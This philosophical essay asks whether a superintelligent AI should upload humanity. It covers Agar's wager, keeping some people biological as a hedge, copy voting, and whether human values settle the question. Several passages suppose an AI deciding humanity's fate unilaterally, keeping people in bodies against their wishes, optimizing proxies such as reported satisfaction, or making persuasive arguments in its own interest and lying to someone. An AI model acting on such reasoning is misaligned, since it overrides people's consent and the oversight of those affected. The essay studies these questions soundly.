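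In *Searle's Wager* (2011), Neil Levy took Agar to mean that any chance of death above zero is enough, and replied that a rule against doing anything that might kill you can't guide action because it forbids too much. Driving to the shops might kill you, and so might falling asleep, if a person lasts only as long as an unbroken stream of consciousness. According to the blog post *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar conceded in his reply, *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012), that the risk has to be high enough to be worth worrying about. He argued that it is, because intelligent people who know the same facts and arguments disagree about whether computers can think, and each side should take seriously the possibility that it is wrong.

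Agar supports this with a story in which an omniscient being offers you a bet on your philosophical commitments. You win a little money if they are true and die if they are false. Agar is pretty sure that physicalism is true but wouldn't take the bet. *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* objects that the story only restates the wager. The story also makes refusing look easier than it is, because its prize is small, whereas the prize for uploading might be thousands of years of life.

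Levy also argued that people who already had excellent health and sharper minds would value uploading differently than we do. Agar considers a similar idea, that a very rich man might prefer the long shot at a hundred million dollars because a single million would hardly affect him. He replies that we can't adopt the rich man's point of view before we have his wealth. This reply seems weak, since by Agar's own account the people who get the choice will already have the more modest enhancements.

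The table also omits some outcomes. In a LessWrong discussion of Agar's paper, *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, one commenter relays a warning that a sadist could copy your emulation millions of times and torture you for eons. Even a small chance of that would strengthen the case for refusing. Another commenter thinks it is confused to ask for the probability that you will "really go on". If Sider is right that there is no fact about survival, *p* isn't the probability of anything, so the wager can't be formulated.

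Agar makes an exception for the terminally ill. Someone with a week to live gains almost nothing by refusing, so she could reasonably upload even if she thought it would probably fail. His argument is strongest for healthy people with long biological lives ahead of them. In our story that group might include nearly everyone, since an AI able to scan eight billion brains could probably cure aging too. It is less clear how cautious these people would be. Agar has argued elsewhere that fear of death would dominate very long lives, but Bhattacharya and Simpson (2014) reply in *Life in Over-abundance* that this depends on doubtful assumptions about how people treat risk.

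### A billion people in reserve

The calculation changes if the AI is deciding for everyone at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rest of everyone's biological life is worth 1 in total. Uploading everyone is worth 10 if people survive it and nothing if they don't, and the chance that they survive is 0.5. If uploading is death and no biological humans remain, humanity has ended as well, which counts as an extra loss of 1. The AI can then compare three policies:

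- Upload nobody: 1
- Upload everyone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5
- Keep a fraction *f* biological: 0.5 × [10(1 − *f*) + *f*] + 0.5 × *f* = 5 − 4*f*

Keeping some people biological is better than uploading everyone as long as *f* is below 12.5 percent, or a billion people. The value falls as *f* rises, so the AI shouldn't aim for a billion. If ten thousand people were enough to keep humanity going, keeping only them would be worth 4.999995. The limit drops to 1.25 percent if the AI puts the chance of survival at 0.9, and rises to 80 percent if it puts the chance at 0.2. If the chance is below 0.1, the AI does best to upload nobody.

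If the end of humanity adds no loss beyond the deaths themselves, uploading everyone is worth 5, and no hedge can beat it. The case for the hedge therefore depends on the size of that extra loss, which depends on why uploading failed. If the emulations felt nothing, the hedge would have saved the only human experience left. If they were conscious but new people, someone who places no special value on our species might put the extra loss close to zero.

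Ordinary caution could lead an AI to hedge, but the reason people are cautious with their savings doesn't apply here. An AI that maximized the expected square root of the total value, for example, would keep one person in nine biological even without the extra loss. An investor spreads her money because she has to live with the result whichever way it goes. When the AI uploads some people and keeps others biological, different people bear the result of each choice. If uploading is death, Ruth dies in the scanner, and Joan's being alive next door doesn't help her.

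Ruth's chance of surviving is 0.5 whether the AI keeps a billion people biological or none. The hedge protects humanity's continuation, so it would be misleading to offer it to her as a reason to feel safer about the scan. It also leaves the people who stay biological worse off. On these numbers, each of them gets a fifth of what they could have expected from uploading.

### Who stays

That loss mostly disappears if people decide for themselves whether to stay biological. Joan is certain that the scan would kill her, so in her view she gives up nothing by staying. Opinion is so divided that far more than a billion people would probably volunteer to stay at first, and the AI wouldn't need to force anyone.

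The AI might not have biological humans for long. If a billion people stay, births among them match deaths, and 2 percent of those remaining upload each year, fewer than ten thousand would be left after about 570 years. The AI would then have to let humanity's biological branch die out or stop the last few thousand from leaving. Stopping them comes out ahead in the calculation, because the extra loss if the branch dies out is as large as the value of everyone's biological life at the start. But this would mean holding people in bodies they wanted to leave, for the sake of a species they might not care about. Paying people to stay would be better. The AI could also store embryos, although it would then be raising children in order to have a reserve.

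### Sharing power with people who can copy themselves

Suppose an emulation copies itself every day, and each copy does the same. With enough hardware, there will be more than eight billion of them after 33 days, and they can all be expected to vote the same way. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once we can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, we must either regulate their creation or modify the rule of one person, one vote. They think a law could limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies even if each copy has the same moral status as anyone else.

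A simple rule would give each scanned person one vote to share among all her copies. This would stop Ruth from gaining votes by copying herself. It would seem less fair thirty years later, when a thousand Ruths with different jobs and opinions each had a thousandth of a vote.

Voting rules wouldn't reduce differences in speed and intelligence. Chalmers thinks people who want to match nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core entirely. People who stay biological will have declined to do that. The sociologist James Hughes hopes for a democracy that treats everyone as a person, however enhanced. Agar accepts that this might work if the gap were moderate and fairly constant, but he sees little chance of a stable arrangement between people whose powers hardly change and people whose powers grow exponentially.

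Emulations could endanger biological humans even if they wished them well. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars and revolutions remain as frequent as usual, but on digital timescales, a biological person would have to live through an implausible number of them. If emulations ran a thousand times faster than brains and had one revolution per century of their own time, they would have ten per calendar year. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that AI systems could make institutions extremely stable by permanently enforcing treaties and constitutions.

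The AI in our story would reliably protect the people who stay biological only if it remained unsure whether uploading is survival, or if its goal gave people's refusals some weight in themselves. If it is trying to minimize deaths and is convinced that uploading is safe, it has most reason to worry about the people who stayed, and it will want to scan them too.

Bostrom and Shulman compare three ways to divide resources: giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds that get far more well-being out of the same resources, and giving the digital minds 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent. To someone who simply adds up well-being, the split is about 99.99 percent as good as giving the digital minds everything. To an ordinary human, it might be more than 90 percent as good as humans having everything, because the total would be so large. Bostrom and Shulman recommend the split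 partly as a hedge against moral error. It fits with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that keeping biological people would use very little of an AI's resources. Making sure that humans still have their 0.01 percent a century later is harder than choosing the split.

### What waiting would cost and what it might teach

Instead of dividing humanity, the AI could wait until it knew more. In the invented example, if it learned for certain whether people survive uploading, it could upload everyone or nobody accordingly, for an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. The best hedge is worth just under 5, so certainty is worth about 0.5. A ten-year delay with a one in ten chance of settling the question is therefore worth about 0.05.

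Whether that is worth the delay depends on how many people would die in the meantime. About 60 million people die each year. At that rate, 600 million people, or 7.5 percent of humanity, would die before they could be scanned if the delay lasted ten years, a loss of up to 0.375. If the AI had cured aging and disease, and people died only from accidents at the rate assumed earlier, about 80,000 people would die in those ten years and the loss would be negligible.

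Walker notes that banning replication would end the life of someone who needed it as surely as shooting them. He compares the choice to being offered a lost Shakespeare play, either in Shakespeare's own hand with the last two pages missing or as a complete copy by an assistant. Most people would care more about having the whole play. The case for copying is stronger for a dying patient, because the original will soon be lost entirely. But the AI could let dying people upload at once and ask only the healthy to wait, which would remove most of the harm of delay. Agar's wager also applies least to the dying.

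By waiting, the AI could learn mostly about consciousness. Researchers could use the time for the implant experiments, which require living brains. Agar expects even these to reveal little. He imagines replacing the parts of your brain that do arithmetic with an electronic implant and asking whether multiplying five by five feels any different. You would still be aware of arriving at 25, whether the implant had been thinking or had only passed its results to the conscious part of your mind. Agar says that if Searle is right, gradual replacement might be like having Alzheimer's disease with an assistant who supplies every forgotten name, so that you never notice the loss.

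No experiment would show whether a conscious emulation of Ruth was Ruth. More time may not settle the question either. Agar observes that philosophers still take ancient Greek views of thought and consciousness seriously, although Greek physics is now only of historical interest. A superintelligent AI might find an argument everyone had missed, but if it also wanted to upload people, they would have good reason to distrust how convincing the argument seemed.

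### Volunteers first

A more cautious policy would take only volunteers, start with a few, and keep their original brains where possible. One reason for this is Bostrom and Shulman's general advice against making many permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the desire to reverse them. Uploading could be such a choice, because an emulation that the AI had made content would not want to go back.

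In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) discuss whom to upload first, drawing on the selection of the first American astronauts and of DNA donors for the Human Genome Project. Candidates must volunteer and give informed consent. Project staff and their relatives are excluded because they might feel pressured to take part. A long training period would give candidates time to understand what they were agreeing to and to withdraw before the procedure. Feygin and colleagues worry that a volunteer might regret the decision but be unable to undo it, and that ethical rules would forbid even switching off the emulation.

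They would accept people between 21 and 65 who dislike conflict and care about others' welfare. They choose these criteria largely to protect everyone else, since they expect the first emulation to become superintelligent. But the age limit of 65 would exclude most of the people who have the least to lose. In our story a more powerful AI already exists, so the first volunteer's character matters less, and starting with a dying 85-year-old woman would make more sense.

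If the AI can scan people without harming them, healthy volunteers don't have to risk anything like what Agar describes. Ruth could be scanned every month and go on living in her body, and the AI would start an emulation only after her body had died. If uploading is survival, she would lose at most a month of memories, and if it is death, she would die when she would have died anyway. She would not have to risk her remaining biological life on a theory of identity, though she would miss some years of greater intelligence and someone might steal her scans.

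If only destructive scans are available, the AI could preserve a dying person's brain and delay slicing it. Preservation doesn't commit anyone to uploading, although *Killed by Bad Philosophy* treats the two as parts of one plan. A stored brain might later be scanned, or repaired and revived as living tissue, but slicing it probably rules out revival. Brains could also be ruined in storage. If each had a one in a thousand chance of being ruined each year, about 10 percent would be lost in a century. A healthy person shouldn't choose storage, since she would be giving up her present life for an uncertain revival.

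None of this makes uploading reversible for someone who has had a destructive scan. Deleting an emulation that regretted the procedure would not bring back the person who entered the scanner. The policy stays reversible, because the AI can stop after the first thousand volunteers and leave everyone else as they were. Those volunteers would show whether the scans were accurate and how emulations got on with their biological neighbors. The AI should also run the emulations at ordinary speed, since Agar raises the possibility that thoughts can go by too fast to be conscious.

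They would not show whether anyone had survived, but people would probably act as if they did. Relatives would call the emulations, find them in good spirits, and conclude that the procedure was safe. People who had been waiting for evidence would begin to sign up without it, and after a few years the only biological humans left might be those who, like Joan, had never been waiting for evidence.

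## Whether human values give a verdict

Joan and Ruth could agree on every fact about the scan and still disagree about how to judge it, so Joan wasn't waiting for evidence. Suppose they both accept that the emulations are conscious, that each one continues somebody's memory and character, and that no living human body remains. Ruth calls this a rescue and Joan calls it a massacre. One of them might be wrong about what human beings value, or they might value different things. Human values also might not give a verdict on a case like this.

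### Features that normally go together

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong calls a situation morally distant if it is far from ours in the respects that matter to morality. He thinks ancient China is further from us in this sense than *Star Wars* is. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, he argues that our moral terms connote features that usually occur together, but in distant situations often don't. His example is a race of slaves born to enjoy serving. Slaves are normally unwilling, so it is hard to say how much of our objection to slavery remains when they are willing. Some choices are still easy, since there would be no point in freeing people who don't want freedom. But Armstrong thinks there is a good case for never creating such a race.

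Similarly, hardly anyone would want to delete eight billion contented emulations once they were running, but that doesn't show that the AI should have created them.

Survival also combines several features. The table shows which of them hold after each procedure, assuming that the emulations work and are conscious, and that people stay awake during gradual replacement.

| Feature of ordinary survival | Destructive scan | Gradual replacement | Non-destructive scan |
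|---|---|---|---|
| Living body | No | Yes, except for the brain | Person yes, emulation no |
| Continuous experience | No, the brain stops before the emulation starts | Yes | Person yes, emulation disputed |
| Memory and character | Yes | Yes | Yes for both |
| Physical continuity | No | Disputed | Person yes, emulation no |
| Recognition by others | Probably | Yes | Person yes, emulation uncertain |

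People have rarely had to decide which of the five features they care about, because a person normally keeps all five while alive and loses them at about the same time at death. Illness sometimes forces the choice. Severe dementia leaves the body alive while memory and character disappear, and relatives may then disagree about how much of the patient is left. A destructive scan does the reverse, preserving memory and character but destroying the body.

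We can't get a verdict by counting the features that remain, because the count depends on how the table divides them. A destructive scan probably keeps two of the five, but it would keep three of six if the table listed memory and character separately.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong gives an example of how hard it is to say what the features are. A program learns to sort images of two digits, one above the other, that are either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the program could sort the images just as well by the upper left curve of a zero, or by hundreds of other details. Only new images, such as a zero above a one, show which features can vary independently. Uploading is like one of these new images because it separates the continuation of a mind from the survival of a body.

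Armstrong uses "model splintering" for the breakdown of the concepts behind a goal, and "concept extrapolation" for extending those concepts to a new situation. Sometimes a concept extends in only one way. A repainted car, for example, is obviously still a car. But the everyday idea of temperature extends in at least two ways, to the quantity physicists define and to how hot or cold things feel. If survival also extends in two ways, one for minds and one for organisms, it may be a mistake to ask which of them is real survival.

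An AI's own goal can break down in the same way. De Blanc (2011) gives the example of an agent whose goal depends on temperature, and therefore on the movement of atoms, and which then adopts a quantum worldview that may not refer to atoms. One way around the problem is to define the goal by what the agent perceives, such as a reward signal, because its possible perceptions stay the same when its theories change. An AI with such a goal would never have to settle whether uploading is survival. But its goal would depend only on its inputs, much as the goal of the AI that maximizes reported satisfaction depends only on reports.

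### Two models of one person

Goodhart's law is usually stated as if people had one set of true values, from which a proxy can diverge. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of essays on AI systems that learn human values, Charlie Steiner argues that people have no such set. A person is a physical system, and anyone who wants to infer her preferences has to choose how to model her, including, for instance, what to do when she says different things at different times. Several models may fit her equally well. In the last essay, *Goodhart*, Steiner says that these can all be acceptable models of the same physical system, so we needn't treat them as rival guesses at one true model.

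Steiner therefore restates the law as a claim about how models diverge. When an AI strongly optimizes for one reasonable model of our values, it tends to push the world into states where other reasonable models give different verdicts.

Suppose that an AI has two models of what Ana values. In the mind model, she wants people's memories and characters to continue. In the organism model, she wants living human beings to stay alive. Both models predict that she will brake for a cyclist, vaccinate her children and grieve for her father, so an AI that began with equal confidence in both would still have equal confidence after a million such observations. But the models disagree about the destructive scan, which would preserve everything Ana values according to the mind model but end eight billion lives she wants to continue according to the organism model.

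The AI could ask Ana which model is right. But if she has never thought about it, she may form a preference by answering, and her answer may depend on how the AI describes the scan.

One reader of Steiner's series objected that the argument shows only that true values would be hard to find. The objection is fair, since a mountain has a height even when people disagree about what it is. But we know what would make an estimate of a mountain's height correct. If both models fit everything there is to know about Ana's brain and history, it is hard to see what else could make one of them the right model of her values. Nobody knows whether both would fit, because her brain might already contain a settled disposition to reject uploading that nothing in her life has revealed.

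### If there is a verdict that nobody knows

The best argument for an undiscovered verdict is that people have extended their values to new cases before, and some of those extensions look like discoveries. Armstrong's example is the statement that all men are created equal, which eventually led to votes for women. The men who wrote it didn't intend that, but it seems natural to say they failed to see what equality required. Someone could likewise say that we have failed to see what our values imply about emulations.

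The obvious way to look for such a verdict is to reflect on our values. The political philosopher John Rawls proposed a method for this called reflective equilibrium. We start with the moral judgments we have made carefully, look for principles that fit them, and revise both until they agree. Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium* presents the method as a response to the worry that our moral judgments are distorted or reflect accidents of personality and history. If people who started with very different judgments all reached the same conclusion about uploading, that would be some evidence that there was an answer to find, though it might only show that human brains are alike.

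There is little sign of convergence so far. Philosophers have thought harder about survival than most people, and their opinions about the teletransporter hardly changed between the two PhilPapers Surveys, which were eleven years apart. That is a short time in philosophy, though, and few of them were trying to reach agreement. The history of equality is also weaker evidence than it looks, because we judge past extensions of our values by values that those extensions helped to produce. If history had gone differently, our descendants might have been just as pleased with the result. Armstrong calls votes for women a successful extrapolation, but he doesn't believe in a "true essence of human value".

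An optimizer that believed human values give a verdict, but hadn't yet found it, should treat the verdict like any other unknown. It could assign probabilities to the mind model and the organism model, look for arguments that would change them, and avoid irreversible steps in the meantime. It might also keep some people biological as a hedge.

That advice assumes that uncertainty about values works like uncertainty about facts, which the philosopher Robert Williams doubts. His *Indeterminate Oughts* says that an agent ought to do whatever has the highest expected value according to the correct values, even if the agent doesn't know what they are. On this view, if the organism model is correct, the AI ought to leave everyone alone, however confident it is in the mind model. Williams may be right, but an AI that doesn't know which model is correct can't use his rule to decide what to do.

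### If each person has a verdict and they differ

Ruth and Joan know the same facts, have heard the same arguments, and have made no mistakes in reasoning, so they may have nothing left to discover. People who differ in this way about whether to have children usually conclude that the answer depends on whose life it is, not that one of them has misread human values.

In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, lists a position that would support this. It holds that there are no facts about what everyone should value, or about how to turn vague feelings into proper preferences. On this view, each person's reflection still converges on a set of preferences, which she can reasonably call her real values.

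An optimizer that accepted this position could upload Ruth and leave Joan alone. It would need a verdict for each person instead of one for all of humanity. Predicting what a person would endorse on reflection is as hard here as it was when endorsement was the standard for consent.

Leaving each decision to the person concerned works less well when people care about what happens to others. Joan may want her sister to stay alive in the ordinary way, or want the human species to continue. If her sister volunteers for the scan, that choice is right by her own values but wrong by Joan's. The AI can let the sister decide, and most of us would probably want it to, but that relies on a view about who has authority over a life, which doesn't follow from either woman's verdict on uploading.

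Dai doubts that reflection can be trusted to give each person an answer. One of his other alternatives is that there are facts about how to turn feelings into preferences. He finds this plausible because it would be strange if there were facts about what is rational but none about how to become rational. If such facts exist, Joan could reflect until her opinions stopped changing and still end up with the wrong preferences. Dai has also pointed out that an emulation might be unable to make the philosophical progress needed to find the right ones, so Joan's emulation might not find them even if it ran for a thousand years.

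He also allows that one person's reflection may have no unique end point. A simple model shows how this could happen even if her opinions always settle. Suppose that Ana starts with one reason in favor of uploading and one against it. Each day she recalls one of her reasons at random, and thinking about it gives her another reason on the same side. As the reasons accumulate, each new one changes the proportion in favor by less, so the proportion settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. If two emulations of Ana reflected independently in this way, there would be a 50 percent probability that one ended up mostly in favor and the other mostly against.

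Real reflection is less passive than this model, and a good argument can reverse years of accumulated opinion. But the model shows that a stable opinion is weak evidence that the verdict existed before the person began reflecting. Testing for such a verdict would require having the same person reflect many times from the same starting point, which is possible only with emulations.

### If there is no verdict

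Suppose Norway required shops to close at sunset. The rule would work in the south, but in the far north the sun doesn't set for weeks in summer, so during those weeks the rule would set no closing time. People there could agree on a sensible new rule, but they would be making a decision, not finding out what the old rule required.

Human values may not give a verdict when only some features of survival are present. People developed their concern about death in a world where minds and bodies ended together, so they never had to settle how much each matters alone. *Arguments for moral indefinability* claims that because we build moral principles on intuitions about ordinary life, we shouldn't expect them to give useful or even consistent answers to very new problems. We can revise a principle until its answer to a strange case satisfies us, but the revised principle may then conflict with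 our intuitions about familiar cases. For instance, someone who decides that only memory and character matter may have to say that a woman with advanced dementia has already died.

The claim that human values don't settle how bad uploading is differs from the claim that it is indeterminate whether Ana is her emulation. Even if Olson is right that the scan definitely kills her, human values might not settle how bad it is to die and leave a conscious successor with all one's memories.

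Even if human values gave no verdict on uploading itself, they would still support many judgments about it. Armstrong notes that although we are confused about the willing slaves, we still know that we don't want to be slaves ourselves. Similarly, a simulated world full of pain is bad under both the mind model and the organism model, and anyone who objects to deception can object to the AI lying to Joan about the scan. The lack of a verdict would therefore not justify the AI in doing whatever it liked.

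It would still have to decide whether to scan people. Ordinary methods for deciding under uncertainty seem out of place here, because, as Williams observes, there is no point in gathering evidence about a question once we know it has no answer. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, develops an alternative using a story from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. A selfish man named Alpha is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet. A man named Omega will come out, and it will be indeterminate whether he is Alpha. Alpha can invest some money now, which will make Omega rich, or spend it on a party. Williams assigns these values to the outcomes:

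| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Party | +10 | −90 |

If there were a 50 percent chance that Omega would be Alpha, the expected value would be 0 for investing and −40 for the party, so Alpha should invest. But if there is no fact about who Omega is, Alpha has no probabilities to average. Williams suggests that an action is permissible if it is best on at least one acceptable way of settling the question, so Alpha may do either. Williams adds that Alpha should choose at random, giving each action a chance that reflects how many of those ways make it best.

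Under this rule, the AI may upload everyone, which is best on the mind model, or nobody, which is best on the organism model. Surprisingly, it may not hedge by keeping ten thousand people biological and uploading the rest, because that isn't best on either model. The case for the hedge came from averaging over the chance that uploading is death, and that average has no clear meaning if there is no fact to be uncertain about.

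I don't expect many people to accept that an AI may decide the fate of humanity at random but may not compromise. Williams's rule is more plausible for Alpha, who is gambling only with his own future. The comparison also leaves out the AI's option of letting Ruth go and Joan stay. If both models give enough weight to people's choices, that option could be best according to each of them, and the AI wouldn't need to choose at random.

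Williams's discussion of delay is more useful. Suppose Alpha can postpone his choice and get a bonus worth 1. If he expects to choose at random later, waiting is worth 56 if Omega is Alpha and −94 if he isn't. Investing at once is better in the first case, and having the party at once is better in the second, so the rule seems to forbid waiting. This is odd, because whether or not Omega is Alpha, Alpha would do best to take the bonus and then make the right choice for that case. The philosopher Adam Elga raised this problem. One of Williams's solutions is to assume, when evaluating waiting in each case, that Alpha will later do what is best in that case. Waiting is then worth 101 or −89, which is the best result in both cases.

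Waiting could likewise be the AI's best choice on both models, but only if it brings some benefit on each. At the accident rate used earlier, about one person in 100,000 would die during a ten-year delay. On the mind model, the delay is worthwhile if it lets the AI reduce the rate of failed scans by more than one in 100,000. On the organism model, the AI gains nothing by keeping uploading possible, so the delay would need another benefit, such as medical knowledge from the same research. If the delay has both kinds of benefit, the AI should wait even though it will never learn which model is right.

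### Avoiding distant situations by default

Armstrong proposes a simpler rule. When the web of connotations around a strong preference breaks down, an AI working out someone's values should automatically penalize the situation and treat it, "initially at least", as one to avoid. Other preferences can outweigh the penalty. He thinks this breakdown has already happened to our ideas about sexuality, for example, and that people may be fine with the result on reflection. But if nothing else in someone's values bears on a distant situation, the AI should avoid it.

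The penalty doesn't follow from the absence of a verdict. An uploaded world that human values don't cover isn't therefore bad by those values, just as the sunset rule doesn't require shops in the far north to stay closed all June. Armstrong doesn't claim that the penalty follows, but defends it as prudence. He calls it an explicit level of status quo bias, which the person whose values the AI is working out might not share.

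A commenter on Armstrong's post thought the penalty could be derived instead of assumed. An AI that maximizes its estimate of human preferences will choose whatever it has most overestimated, so it should guess low when in doubt. Suppose it compares a thousand familiar futures with a thousand distant ones, all really worth 0. Its errors follow a bell curve, with a typical size of 1 for the familiar futures and 10 for the distant ones. The best-looking familiar future will seem worth about 3, and the best-looking distant one about 32. If every distant future were really worth −10, the best-looking one would still seem worth about 22, and the AI would choose it. When asked four years later whether he now agreed, Armstrong said he believed he did.

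This is a good argument for caution, and it doesn't favor the present as such. But it applies only if the distant futures have a correct value that the AI can overestimate. It therefore supports Armstrong's rule if there is an undiscovered verdict, or one for each person, but not if there is none. The commenter also noted that the separate penalty disappears if the AI keeps track of all its uncertainty instead of relying on single estimates.

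Steiner reaches a similar rule without assuming a correct value. He thinks the whole idea of human preferences breaks down in strange states where models of our preferences disagree. He considers that breakdown bad, and thinks there is no indescribably wonderful world to be found in those states. In one of his examples, nine of ten models of your tastes rate a meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000. An AI that averaged the ratings would serve you the meal, and most of us would rather it didn't. But this argument relies on a preference about how an AI should handle conflicting models, and someone adventurous might not share it. The uploaded world may also be less strange than Steiner suggests. If emulations wanted things much as we do, the idea of human preferences would still apply to them, and only some of our preferences about death would break down.

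Another commenter tested the rule by reversing the starting point. In a version adapted to uploading, people have lived as emulations for a thousand years, and an AI offers to move them into living bodies. They have never had to care about flesh, and their ideas about safety and death would no longer fit after the move. Under Armstrong's rule, the AI should leave them in the computer, just as it should leave us in our bodies. This suggests that the rule is a preference for whatever people already have.

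Armstrong replies that he wants to work out the values of actual people, so their present values get a special place. That explains why the AI should consult us rather than our imaginary descendants, but not why our silence should count as a no, since some of us have present values that welcome change.

Irreversibility gives a better reason for caution. The AI can leave Joan alone today and still upload her tomorrow, but if it slices her brain and the organism model is right, it can't undo her death. The emulated people in the reversed example could ask the AI to keep their programs running while they tried out bodies, so their choice would be easier to undo. Leaving people alone is also irreversible for the few who will die in accidents each year, but a destructive scan of everyone would be irreversible for all of them at once.

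Every future open to an AI powerful enough to scan everyone may be unfamiliar. One of Steiner's readers made the general point that sometimes every option is unlike the past, especially if we want AI systems to invent new technologies. Curing aging would leave people in their bodies but let them live for thousands of years, and our ideas about careers, marriage and inheritance would probably no longer fit such lives either. Armstrong's rule can at most rank such futures by how much of the web they break. For healthy people, it would then rank a non-destructive scan above gradual replacement, and gradual replacement above a destructive scan.

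When the AI knows that two interpretations of a goal no longer agree, it can also ask people which one they want, which is more useful than applying a penalty. Armstrong's group published a benchmark for programs that learn from pictures of smiling faces with the word "happy" on them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad". When a program meets smiling faces marked "sad", it should notice that the two features no longer match and produce several candidates for its goal. An AI that did this before scanning anyone could tell people that "keep everyone alive" now has at least two meanings and ask which they want. Their answers might be new decisions instead of reports of old values, and Ruth and Joan would still disagree, but the AI would not have settled the matter by destroying one side's only way of being alive.

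The default is least useful to someone who is dying, because her familiar future is an ordinary death, which is bad under both models. If she wants to be scanned, Armstrong's penalty should be set aside, since staying close to the world that human values were made for would mean dying.
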